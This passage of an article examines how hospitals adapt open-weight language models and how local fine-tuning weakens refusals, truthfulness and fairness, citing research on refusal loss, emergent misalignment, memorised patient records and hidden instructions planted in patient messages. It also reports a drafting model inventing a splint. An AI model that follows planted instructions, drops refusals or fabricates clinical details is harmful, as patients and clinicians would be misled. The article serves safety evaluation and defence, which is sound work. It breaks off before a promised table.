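# Governing AI models that hospitals and small institutions fine-tune for themselves

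## What does a hospital build when it adapts an open-weight model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models over the internet without publishing the parameters. Other developers publish theirs, including Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen), and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, run it on their own machines and alter it, within the terms of its licence.

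Some hospitals now run open-weight models exactly as they downloaded them. Others train the models further on their own patients' records and use the retrained models in care. This training gives a hospital a model that nobody else has and that the original developer never tested, which raises the question of who should check it, and how.

### Whether the parameters change

The base model is the model as its developer released it. A hospital can adapt it to local work in several ways, and the main difference for safety is whether they change the model's parameters.

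Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, also called weights, so a hospital that deletes its prompt has the original base model again. The hospital writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model receives these along with each question. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), which looks at the choice from a health system's position, calls the version with examples "in-context learning" and notes that it modifies no weights.

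Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software searches the hospital's documents for text relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how this works at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Every prompt there begins with the date, the hospital's location and the clinician's name and role. Next come the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, each with the date it was recorded. The software then adds up to 20 clinical documents from the patient's record, stopping at 50,000 characters.

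Retrieval can greatly improve a model's accuracy on questions about a hospital's own documents. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where one open-weight model answered 180 such questions under different conditions. With no documents, it got 10.7% right, and nearly all of those were questions where the correct answer was that the information was unavailable. It got 81.3% right with the top ten passages from a single search, and 97.2% when it could search, open and count through the documents itself. Because the developers wrote the questions, the exact figures may overstate the system's accuracy, but the model's parameters were identical throughout, so the whole gain came from the documents and search tools it was given.

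Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The hospital collects example inputs paired with the outputs it wants, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come closer to those. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, and it takes a lot of memory because the algorithm must also store, for each parameter, the direction in which to move it and usually two running averages of past moves. Training an adapter needs less memory because the hospital leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a small set of added parameters. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

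### One LoRA layer in numbers

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large grids of parameters. A typical matrix, W, turns a list of 4,096 numbers, x, into another list of 4,096 numbers, so it has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters. Full fine-tuning learns a correction for each of them.

LoRA builds the correction out of two thin matrices. A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, which makes 131,072 to train, or 0.78% of the original. The layer then computes

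Wx + (α/16) · B(Ax)

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Multiplying by A squeezes the 4,096 numbers down to 16, and multiplying by B spreads those 16 back out to 4,096. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. B starts at zero, so on the first step of training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, and the hospital attaches adapters to two such matrices in each layer. It then trains 64 × 131,072 numbers, about 8.4 million, or roughly 0.1% of the model. At two bytes per number, they fit in a 17-megabyte file. The hospital can keep that file separate and load it when needed, or permanently add the correction to W, which produces a model of the original size with different weights.

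The correction applies to everything that passes through the layer, whatever the subject, so training on harmless hospital text can also shift behaviour the developer built in on purpose, such as refusing dangerous requests. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### A 200-bed hospital and its inbox

Patients at a hypothetical 200-bed hospital send messages through an online portal about everything from repeat prescriptions to chest pain. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts a primary care physician's typical daily load at about 150 inbox messages and an hour and a half of work. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* reports that automatic sorting was not in wide use as of 2024 and that clinicians typically answered messages in order of arrival.

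The hospital asks its nurses to label a few thousand past messages as urgent or routine. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trains a LoRA adapter on the labelled messages, and runs the adapted model on a machine in its own building. The model returns one word for each new message, and the messages it marks urgent go to the top of the nurses' queue. A false alarm takes a minute of a nurse's time, but a missed urgent message can leave a patient with chest pain waiting behind refill requests.

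Researchers have built similar systems. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) trained two models to judge which of two portal messages is more urgent and to sort an inbox on that basis. On average, they beat every method it compared them with. However, several rounds of filtering had limited the test to pairs in which the clinician's reply made the difference in urgency clear, and a real inbox also contains pairs that are harder to compare. The paper also points out that a message ranked low can stay at the bottom indefinitely as new ones come in above it.

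*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting for classifying messages by urgency. The fine-tuned classifier scored 0.810 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1, while a prompted Qwen model scored 0.295. This is limited evidence for fine-tuning, because a model with only half a billion parameters wrote all the messages, and we can't infer much from a small prompted model about how a large one would do. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* included a simple statistical method that weighs the words in a message in its comparison. A hospital that skips this step won't know whether it needed a language model.

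### Who fine-tunes and who only hosts

Severance Hospital in Seoul is the clearest case of a hospital that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own records and put it into routine use. The model drafts emergency department discharge summaries and pre-anaesthetic assessments. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. Saltlux, a Korean company, made Luxia 2 by training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 further on Korean text. The project team then trained Luxia 2 on 90 gigabytes of medical text and 9 gigabytes of general text, outside the hospital. Only the last step used patient records, and it took place inside the hospital. Physicians wrote reference answers for 300 cases of each document type, and the team fine-tuned the model on those. The project began in June 2024, the first service went live that November,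 and the total cost was less than $1.5 million, including equipment and labour.

So the model that Severance's doctors use has had three rounds of further training since Meta tested it. The quality of its drafts varied by task. Before launch, two physicians each rated 100 discharge summaries and 100 pre-anaesthetic assessments. For medical correctness, the summaries averaged 4.73 out of 5 and the assessments 3.88. In 33 of the 200 ratings of the assessments (16.5%), the physician judged that the draft would make decisions worse.

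In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the discharge model in a simulated record system. They report that it was trained on 592 cases. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented entry, a splint and a dressing that no one had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented procedures, but the least experienced physician left them in.

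NYU Langone Health in New York went further than adapting an open-weight model and trained its own base models. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a model with 109 million parameters trained on 7.25 million clinical notes on 387,144 patients. The team then fine-tuned it for five predictions, including death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, Lang1, which was trained from scratch on a mixture of NYU records and internet text in sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The computing for the 1-billion-parameter version cost about $180,000 at cloud prices. Both models are relevant here because the hospital makes and uses them, and the Lang1 study is also one of the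 better tests of how much fine-tuning helps.

Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't, so guessing gets 50%. Averaged over five tasks, the fine-tuned Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters scored 85.2%, and a general model with 70 billion parameters and a LoRA adapter scored 80.5%. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, scored 72.5%, and GPT-4o scored 59.5%. The LoRA result matters to most hospitals because few will train a base model. It shows that a mid-sized model with an adapter beat a model nearly ten times larger that hadn't been trained on the task.

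The Brussels hospital runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, without modifying it, and relies on retrieval. Griot and colleagues report that 28 physicians tried the assistant for a month, and 64% of them used it daily. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations, mostly to find or summarise information. The study measured adoption but not clinical outcomes or time savings. Hokkaido's platform also runs an unmodified model, Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. The platform has been on the hospital's closed network since 14 September 2026. Staff can use it to look up hospital rules, transcribe scanned letters or plot data. It does not yet connect to the electronic record, so it works from exported files.

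China has the most reported deployments, and the least is known about them. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of the country's top 100 hospitals up to June 2025 and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of them. The first came on 10 February 2025, less than a month after the release date they give for the model, and 37 were running within a month of that. Hospitals most often wanted help with diagnosis (60% of deployments). Only 36% of the announcements indicated any assessment before launch, and none described how the hospital did it.

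It is also hard to tell from such announcements which hospitals changed the model. At least 64% of the deployments were private, meaning that the hospital controls where the model runs, whether or not it has retrained it. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from early 2025, lists some hospitals that connected DeepSeek to a local store of documents, which is hosting with retrieval, and others that built their own models, such as West China Hospital with a 72-billion-parameter model. Smaller hospitals tended to pick smaller versions of DeepSeek.

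### Is fine-tuning worth it?

Hospitals most often cite privacy, which is a good reason to run a model in-house but not to retrain it. South Korean rules require hospitals to keep medical records on servers inside the country, and Hokkaido's network has no route for patient data to reach an outside provider. The NYU team adds that removing names from notes may no longer be enough, since a language model might still identify the patient. But Brussels and Hokkaido keep patient data inside without changing any of the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on records also creates a privacy risk, because a model can retain pieces of its training data.

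Language is a better reason to fine-tune a model, though a weaker one than it used to be. Korean clinicians mix Korean and English in the same note, and in 2024 Severance had little choice but to train a small model to handle this. In 2026, the unmodified Kimi K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 on that year's Japanese medical licensing examination. Ward notes are messier than exam questions, but a hospital starting today has less need to teach a large model its language.

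The strongest argument for fine-tuning is that some predictions depend on local records. Whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days depends on the hospital, its patients and how its staff write records, and a model can't look the answer up. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned one clinical model separately for each of four hospitals in the same system. This improved accuracy at ranking patients by readmission risk by between 0.25% and 11.74%, with the largest gain where data were scarce. *ReMedi* (2026) found that prompted models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly predicted readmission and length of stay little better than chance, and that fine-tuned models did better.

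Fine-tuning a small model can also save a hospital money on hardware. The Brussels server cost $400,000, which Griot and colleagues concede most hospitals can't afford. They estimate that the equipment for a smaller model costs under $50,000. Lv and colleagues estimate that a version of DeepSeek with 32 billion parameters costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, and the full version at least 2 million. But small models are often poor at specialised work until someone trains them for it. *Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Swiss hospital study in which the best untuned models of 8 to 24 billion parameters scored 0.33 to 0.34 at finding identifying details in French records, while a conventional fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

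General models are improving quickly, however, which can weaken the case for fine-tuning. *Building Models of Neurological Language* (Watkins, 2025) describes a University College London project that planned to fine-tune a model on the records of a specialist neurology hospital. The team dropped the plan. Watkins judged that the model would have lost its advantage by the time it was ready, because large general models with retrieval often matched or beat smaller fine-tuned ones. He based this on other people's published evaluations, not on tests of a finished neurology model, so it is more a judgement about where to spend effort than an experimental result. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) also found that general-purpose models tended to outperform medically specialised ones, particularly at answering questions.

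The results in favour of fine-tuning also become outdated quickly. In 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that specialised models with 345 million parameters beat every prompted model it tested, but the largest of those was GPT-3. The comparison for Lang1 included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and several generations of models have come out since. A fine-tuned model also needs upkeep, since the hospital may have to retrain it after changing how staff write notes.

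My reading of this evidence would be too generous to either side if it ignored the kind of task.

Fine-tuning works best when the hospital wants a narrow prediction or label and has thousands of its own past cases to train on, while retrieval works best when the answer is already in a document. Sorting messages by urgency is a narrow labeling task, so the 200-bed hospital has a reasonable case for training an adapter, but it should first try a current general model with a careful prompt on the same messages.

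### The comparison with laboratory tests

American hospitals already make some of their own diagnostic tests. A test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses is called a laboratory-developed test (LDT). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the federal program that certifies and inspects laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, spent decades in dispute with laboratories over whether LDTs are devices.

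The message-sorting model is like the LDT in that one institution both makes it and uses it on patients. A hospital that buys a test kit or a finished AI product can hold the manufacturer to its claims, but no outside company is responsible for how the message-sorting model performs. Meta or Alibaba can describe how a base model performed at release, but neither has seen the nurses' labels or the adapter trained on them.

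## Do a model's safety properties survive local fine-tuning?

A model's safety properties often survive local fine-tuning only in part. Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviours that the developer trained into the base model, even when the new data is harmless and nobody intends to weaken them. The size of the loss depends on the base model, the data and the training method. But a few medical models have turned out safer than the general models they came from.

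### What a hospital could lose

A hospital relies on a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help stealing opioids from a ward. The model should also indicate when it lacks the information to answer, and it shouldn't invent facts. The Severance model did invent one when it added a splint to a discharge summary. The model should work about equally well for men and women, young and old, and urban and rural patients. If it reads letters and messages, it should treat them as information and not follow instructions written into them. It also shouldn't reproduce one patient's record in a text about another.

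Which of these failures matters most depends on the model's job. The 200-bed hospital's message sorter returns a single word, so in normal use it can hardly give dangerous advice or leak a record. But it can rank some patients' messages too low, or follow an instruction in a message to answer "urgent". A model that drafts summaries or answers staff questions can fail in all six ways.

Most studies of fine-tuned models measure refusal, which is easy to score. Researchers send the model requests it should refuse and count how many it answers. A few studies have also measured truthfulness and bias. The evidence on admitting uncertainty, hidden instructions and memorised records is more indirect.

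### Refusals after harmless training

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

Those models are now several generations old, but later ones behave similarly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each collection, using versions without safety-related questions. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than its base model.

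The researchers also tested whether the content of the data or the training procedure caused the loss of safety. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the same questions, it lost far less safety than it had with the original answers. So the damage came mainly from what was new in the data. This is a problem for hospitals, because they fine-tune models to teach them something new.

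Fine-tuning on medical data can also make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. *SafeTune* (2026) reports on a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard list of dangerous requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only medical accuracy would have missed the change. Not every answer the model gave instead of refusing was dangerous. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs without leaving a log entry, for example, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations.

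Refusals fell much less in another medical test. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 9,502 medical exam and research questions. Gemma-2 2B then failed to refuse 11.8% of 200 HarmBench requests, up from 1.5% before training. Another model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before training, so the test could not show a decline.

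The amount of data and the training method also matter. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples, and tested the models on a different list of harmful requests. The table gives the share of dangerous requests that each model failed to refuse or, in the Guo rows, answered unsafely.

| Base model | Training | Before | After | Source |
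|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,000 consultations | 13.0% | 42.5% | *SafeTune* |
| Gemma-2 2B | 9,502 medical questions, LoRA | 1.5% | 11.8% | Paramkusham |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9,502 medical questions, LoRA | 8.5% | 13.3% | Paramkusham |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 general examples, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 general examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
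| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 general examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 general examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% | Guo and colleagues |

The 75.4% figure probably overstates what a careful hospital would see. The same training cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Any hospital would notice that something had gone wrong with such a model. The LoRA results are more worrying because Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU after training on 5,000 examples.

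The 200-bed hospital plans to train a LoRA adapter on a few thousand messages. Fine-tuning on that much data barely changed Qwen's safety but greatly reduced Llama's, and the hospital could not have predicted this difference from the "before" column.

The form of the answers may explain part of the gap between the two medical results. Consultations teach a model to give a full, helpful reply to whatever a person asks, while exam questions mostly teach it to pick an option. If so, a model fine-tuned to sort messages should lose less of its safety training than a chatbot fine-tuned on doctors' replies. But the two studies also used different models, so this is only a plausible guess.

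### Medical models compared with their base models

Several research groups have released open-weight models with extra medical training. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 of these models with the general-purpose models they came from. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medicine. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

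Medical training had no consistent effect on safety. The violation rate fell in 7 of the 14 pairs, and the average change across all 14 was a drop of 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma became less safe, and the 27-billion-parameter version became safer.

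The robot setting limits how far these results apply to hospitals. The models had to reply with structured commands for the robot, and Nakao and Takemoto point to evidence that refusals are weaker in such formats than in ordinary text. Many of the models also performed badly before any medical training. The Llama family as a whole broke the principles in 80.7% of cases on average, which leaves little room to get worse. Developers also trained these models on general medical material, not one hospital's records. The study is good evidence that medical fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe, but it doesn't show how often a discharge-summary model would stop refusing.

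Results from text conversations are less encouraging. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two II-Medical models scored lower on a Japanese-language test of medical ethics than the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from.

### Truthfulness, contradiction and bias

Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Medical training lowered Gemma's score from 0.531 to 0.462 and Llama's from 0.434 to 0.408, while TinyLlama's hardly changed. Training on legal or financial data raised Llama's score by about 0.02, even though the model refused slightly fewer dangerous requests afterwards. Since truthfulness and refusal can change independently, a hospital can't use a refusal test to check for truthfulness.

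TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model expresses uncertainty when a patient's record doesn't contain the answer. Hokkaido's unmodified model detected that the answer was missing when it had no documents, but local training could easily weaken this behaviour. If all 300 reference answers for a drafting task are complete and confident, the training never rewards the model for writing that an allergy history is missing.

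*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested behaviour closer to clinical work. It compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text, using pairs of invented cases with the same clinical content, one written tidily and the other in a more difficult form.

In one set of cases, the patient's account contradicted the evidence, for instance by denying drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol damage. The base model abandoned 27.3% of its correct judgements under this pressure, and the fine-tuned model abandoned 50% (14 of 28). In another set, everyday language replaced medical terms, such as "throwing up blood" for haematemesis, and the models had to judge how urgent the case was. The base model abandoned 21.1% of its correct judgements in this set, and the fine-tuned model abandoned 29.4%.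 This second test is almost identical to the message sorter's task, because patients don't write in medical terms.

The study tested for bias by changing only the patient's sex, age, or urban or rural home, in ways that shouldn't affect the judgement. The base model's answer changed in 6 of 40 cases and the fine-tuned model's in 13. Chance could explain this gap, since a Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The paper's own significance test compares the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, not with its base model. The study also covers only one fine-tuned model, and another language model did the scoring. It is weak evidence that fine-tuning causes bias, but it gives a hospital good reason to test its own model.

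There is even less evidence on how local fine-tuning affects a model's resistance to hidden instructions. Nakao and Takemoto cite a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* that found commercial medical models highly vulnerable to manipulation that led to unsafe recommendations. Local training could increase or reduce this vulnerability. A model trained to sort messages by always returning a label, whatever the message says, might become less likely to follow instructions hidden in one, while a drafting model trained to use every part of a note might become more likely to follow them.

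### Scores that change for the wrong reasons

A hospital needs a reliable measurement before it can say that its model has become less safe, but safety scores can vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly complied with 73% of the unsafe requests in one run and 82% in another, a difference of about 40 out of 440 requests. Scores also varied when they tested the same model repeatedly, and varied more after fine-tuning than before.

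A hospital therefore can't determine how safe its own adapter is from a research average over several seeds. It will use one particular adapter, and if it retrains with the same data next month, it will get a different one.

Scoring errors can be much larger than this. Paramkusham counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but an early version of the search did not recognise curly apostrophes, which Llama often used. As a result, Llama appeared to fail on 70.2% of dangerous requests after legal training, when the corrected figure was 10.2%. The first version of the paper reported the higher figure as a collapse in safety.

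### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they don't fully agree.

The simplest explanation of why fine-tuning can weaken safety training is that a model's first few words shape the rest of its reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When a model starts with "I'm sorry", a refusal almost always follows. But nearly every example in an ordinary training set starts by answering the question. Fine-tuning on such examples makes the model more likely to start with an answer everywhere, including after dangerous requests, and once it has started to answer, it tends to continue.

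Guo and colleagues found evidence for something similar inside the model. They tracked how strongly each layer of a Llama model favoured refusing or complying with a harmful request. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. Replacing the final layer's output with the original model's restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. They conclude that the model can still recognise a dangerous request, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, which turns recognition into refusal. Beginning the reply with a refusal phrase also restored many refusals, which fits both accounts.

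Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a mathematical explanation based on how parameters move during training. They treat a model's parameters as a point in a space with billions of directions, and assume that safety depends mostly on a few of them. For a small parameter change Δθ, the loss of safety is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is a matrix (the Fisher information matrix) that measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in each direction. Movement in most directions costs almost nothing, but even a short step in a sensitive one costs a lot.

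Springer and colleagues argue that training on an unrelated task may at first miss the few directions that matter for safety, but that its path then curves toward them. Without this curve, the loss of safety would be harder to explain, because training can move in billions of directions and should almost always miss those few.

A model with only two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both start at zero, and safety depends only on b. Suppose training reduces −a + c·a·b, where c is a small positive number. At the start, changing b has no effect on this quantity, so training only increases a. Once a is above zero, lowering b also reduces the quantity, so b starts to fall. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about −c·t²/2. The safety loss grows with the square of b, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

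Springer and colleagues prove that the loss grows at least this fast early in training, for a model of any size, if three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few sensitive directions, training must begin by nearly missing them, and its path must then bend towards them. They call the damage "structurally inevitable", but that is true only under these conditions, and whether the third holds depends on the task. The simplest form of the proof also assumes that the base model is perfectly safe.

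The experiments support parts of the argument. They confirmed that a few directions dominate F. With full fine-tuning, datasets that moved the parameters further in those directions mostly did more damage. The pattern was unclear with LoRA, the method a small hospital is most likely to use. The experiments also did not measure the t⁴ growth.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B as it was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Its parameters kept drifting in directions associated with unsafe behaviour. The safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0 during the early, fastest drift, then dropped below 1.0 as the drift slowed. A hospital that tested its model halfway through such a run could conclude that the model was still safe.

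### Where the explanations conflict

Springer and colleagues' explanation requires safety to be highly sensitive to changes in some directions before fine-tuning starts. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made most layers about a hundred times less sensitive, and that the last layers became sensitive again only after fine-tuning. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the teams used different models and example answers, so they could both be right about what they measured.

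They also differ from Wang and colleagues on why safety seems to fail suddenly. A t⁴ curve is smooth and looks sudden only because it starts slowly. Wang and colleagues instead describe a safe region that tolerates some movement but has a steep drop at its edge.

Researchers also disagree about which fine-tuning examples make a model less safe. Earlier researchers blamed a minority of examples whose effect on the parameters conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples with the least conflict. The share of unsafe answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. So choosing examples with little conflict helped, but conflict can't be the main cause.

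Which explanation is right matters to a hospital because they predict different kinds of damage. If fine-tuning mostly affects how a reply begins, the loss may be limited to refusals and fairly easy to repair (the next section covers how). If Springer and colleagues are right that every safety property has its own sensitive directions, training could damage truthfulness while leaving refusals intact. In Paramkusham's results, truthfulness and refusals sometimes moved in opposite directions, which fits the second explanation better. But for refusals, the evidence for the first explanation is stronger, because Guo and colleagues changed the model's internal signals directly and saw the preference for refusing return.

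### Could errors in hospital data make it worse?

The training data discussed so far has been harmless. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This is relevant to hospitals because researchers now study the effect using wrong medical advice, among other data.

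Springer and colleagues included a dataset of bad medical advice in their experiments. They sent each model 520 harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Everyday dialogues to summarise | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
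| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice clearly damaged Llama's safety more than fine-tuning on harmless data did. It damaged Qwen's safety only slightly more than a hundred maths problems did, so most of the damage to Qwen may have had little to do with the advice being wrong. The test measures only compliance with harmful requests, so these figures don't establish the broader claim of emergent misalignment, that the model behaves badly even when nobody asks it to.

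Real hospital data contains errors too, but they are usually scattered among correct entries. For example, a nurse might mark an urgent message as routine, or a doctor might copy an old medication list into a new note. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a small percentage of harmful examples among harmless ones was enough to reduce safety, but that finding may not apply to honest mistakes like these.

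Paramkusham comes closer to testing the effect of mistakes in training data, though not in medicine, because the medical questions it deliberately altered kept their correct answers. In part of the financial data, the alterations made the answers wrong, and neither refusals nor truthfulness changed in a consistent direction. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that scattered mistakes probably won't make a hospital's model malicious.

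The more likely danger is that the model copies a consistent mistake in its training data. If nurses have usually marked dizziness in older patients as routine, the message sorter will do so too, and it will look accurate when the hospital compares it with the nurses' labels. Drafting models can also add new mistakes to the training data. If a doctor misses an invented procedure in a draft, as one did in the Severance test, and the hospital later retrains its model on the drafts that doctors accepted, the invented procedure becomes part of a reference answer.

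### Patient records inside the model

A model has memorised a record if it can reproduce details that appear nowhere else in its training data. Memorisation is a natural result of training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the example text more probable. The model can make common phrases more probable by learning general patterns, but an unusual name, a phone number or a rare combination of diagnoses may follow no pattern, so the model can improve only by storing the details. Repetition makes memorisation more likely. Hospital records repeat a lot of text because staff copy old notes into new ones, and training usually passes over the same examples several times.

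An adapter won't necessarily store the messages it was trained on, but its small size doesn't prevent it from doing so. The 200-bed hospital's adapter takes up 17 megabytes, while 3,000 messages of 500 characters each take up about 1.5 megabytes.

Whether fine-tuning rewards memorisation depends on the task and the training setup. If the hospital sets training to score only the label, training does not directly reward the message sorter for reproducing messages. Some training software scores the whole text by default, which does reward reproduction. A drafting model has to learn to write clinical text, so its training always rewards it for reproducing the reference answers, and any memorised details can appear in its normal output.

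Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning adds to privacy risks in general. Chen, Tang and colleagues argue this in *The Janus Interface* (2024), and Fraser and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training a model to reason at greater length increased privacy risks along with other safety risks. A hospital can't tell from either paper how much its own adapter would leak.

Running the model in-house limits who can see a leak, but staff may still see details of patients they aren't treating. Removing names before training helps, but the NYU team warned that it may not be enough. A hospital that shares the adapter file with a neighbouring clinic may also be sharing parts of its records. If a patient's data later has to be removed, the hospital would have to delete the original record and retrain the adapter without it, because whatever the adapter learned from the record stays in its parameters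 until then.

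## Can lost safety behaviour be kept or restored?

A hospital can usually keep or restore most of a model's refusals, often with fewer than a hundred extra training examples and little loss of accuracy. Researchers have shown this mainly on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They have tested other safety properties much less, so a repaired model may refuse dangerous requests again but still make up clinical details, such as a splint.

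### Removing risky examples before training

Wang and colleagues score each training example by the small change it would make to the model's parameters. They train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, which gives them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. For each layer, they measure how far the example's change points towards danger and subtract how far it points towards safety, then add up the results to get the score.

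To test the scores, they ranked the examples in a dataset by risk and fine-tuned a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.8% of harmful requests unsafely after training on the riskiest group from Dolly, and 4.7% after training on the safest. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, which answered 28.9% unsafely after training on the riskiest group and 2.0% after training on the safest. They worked less well for Llama, which still gave 28.0% unsafe answers after training on the group that Qwen's scores ranked safest.

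These experiments used general instructions, not medical text, and measured safety rather than how well each model had learned its task. This second limit matters because a hospital's model may need the riskiest examples to learn its task. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or maths formatting did the most damage to safety, and discharge summaries are full of lists. The method is also a lot of work for one engineer, who would first have to train a deliberately harmful model.

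### Adding refusals to the training data

A much easier method is to mix some dangerous requests, each answered with a refusal, into the hospital's own data. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven tasks, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The researchers added one safety example for every hundred ordinary ones (about 92 for MedQA), taken from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely after LoRA training on MedQA.

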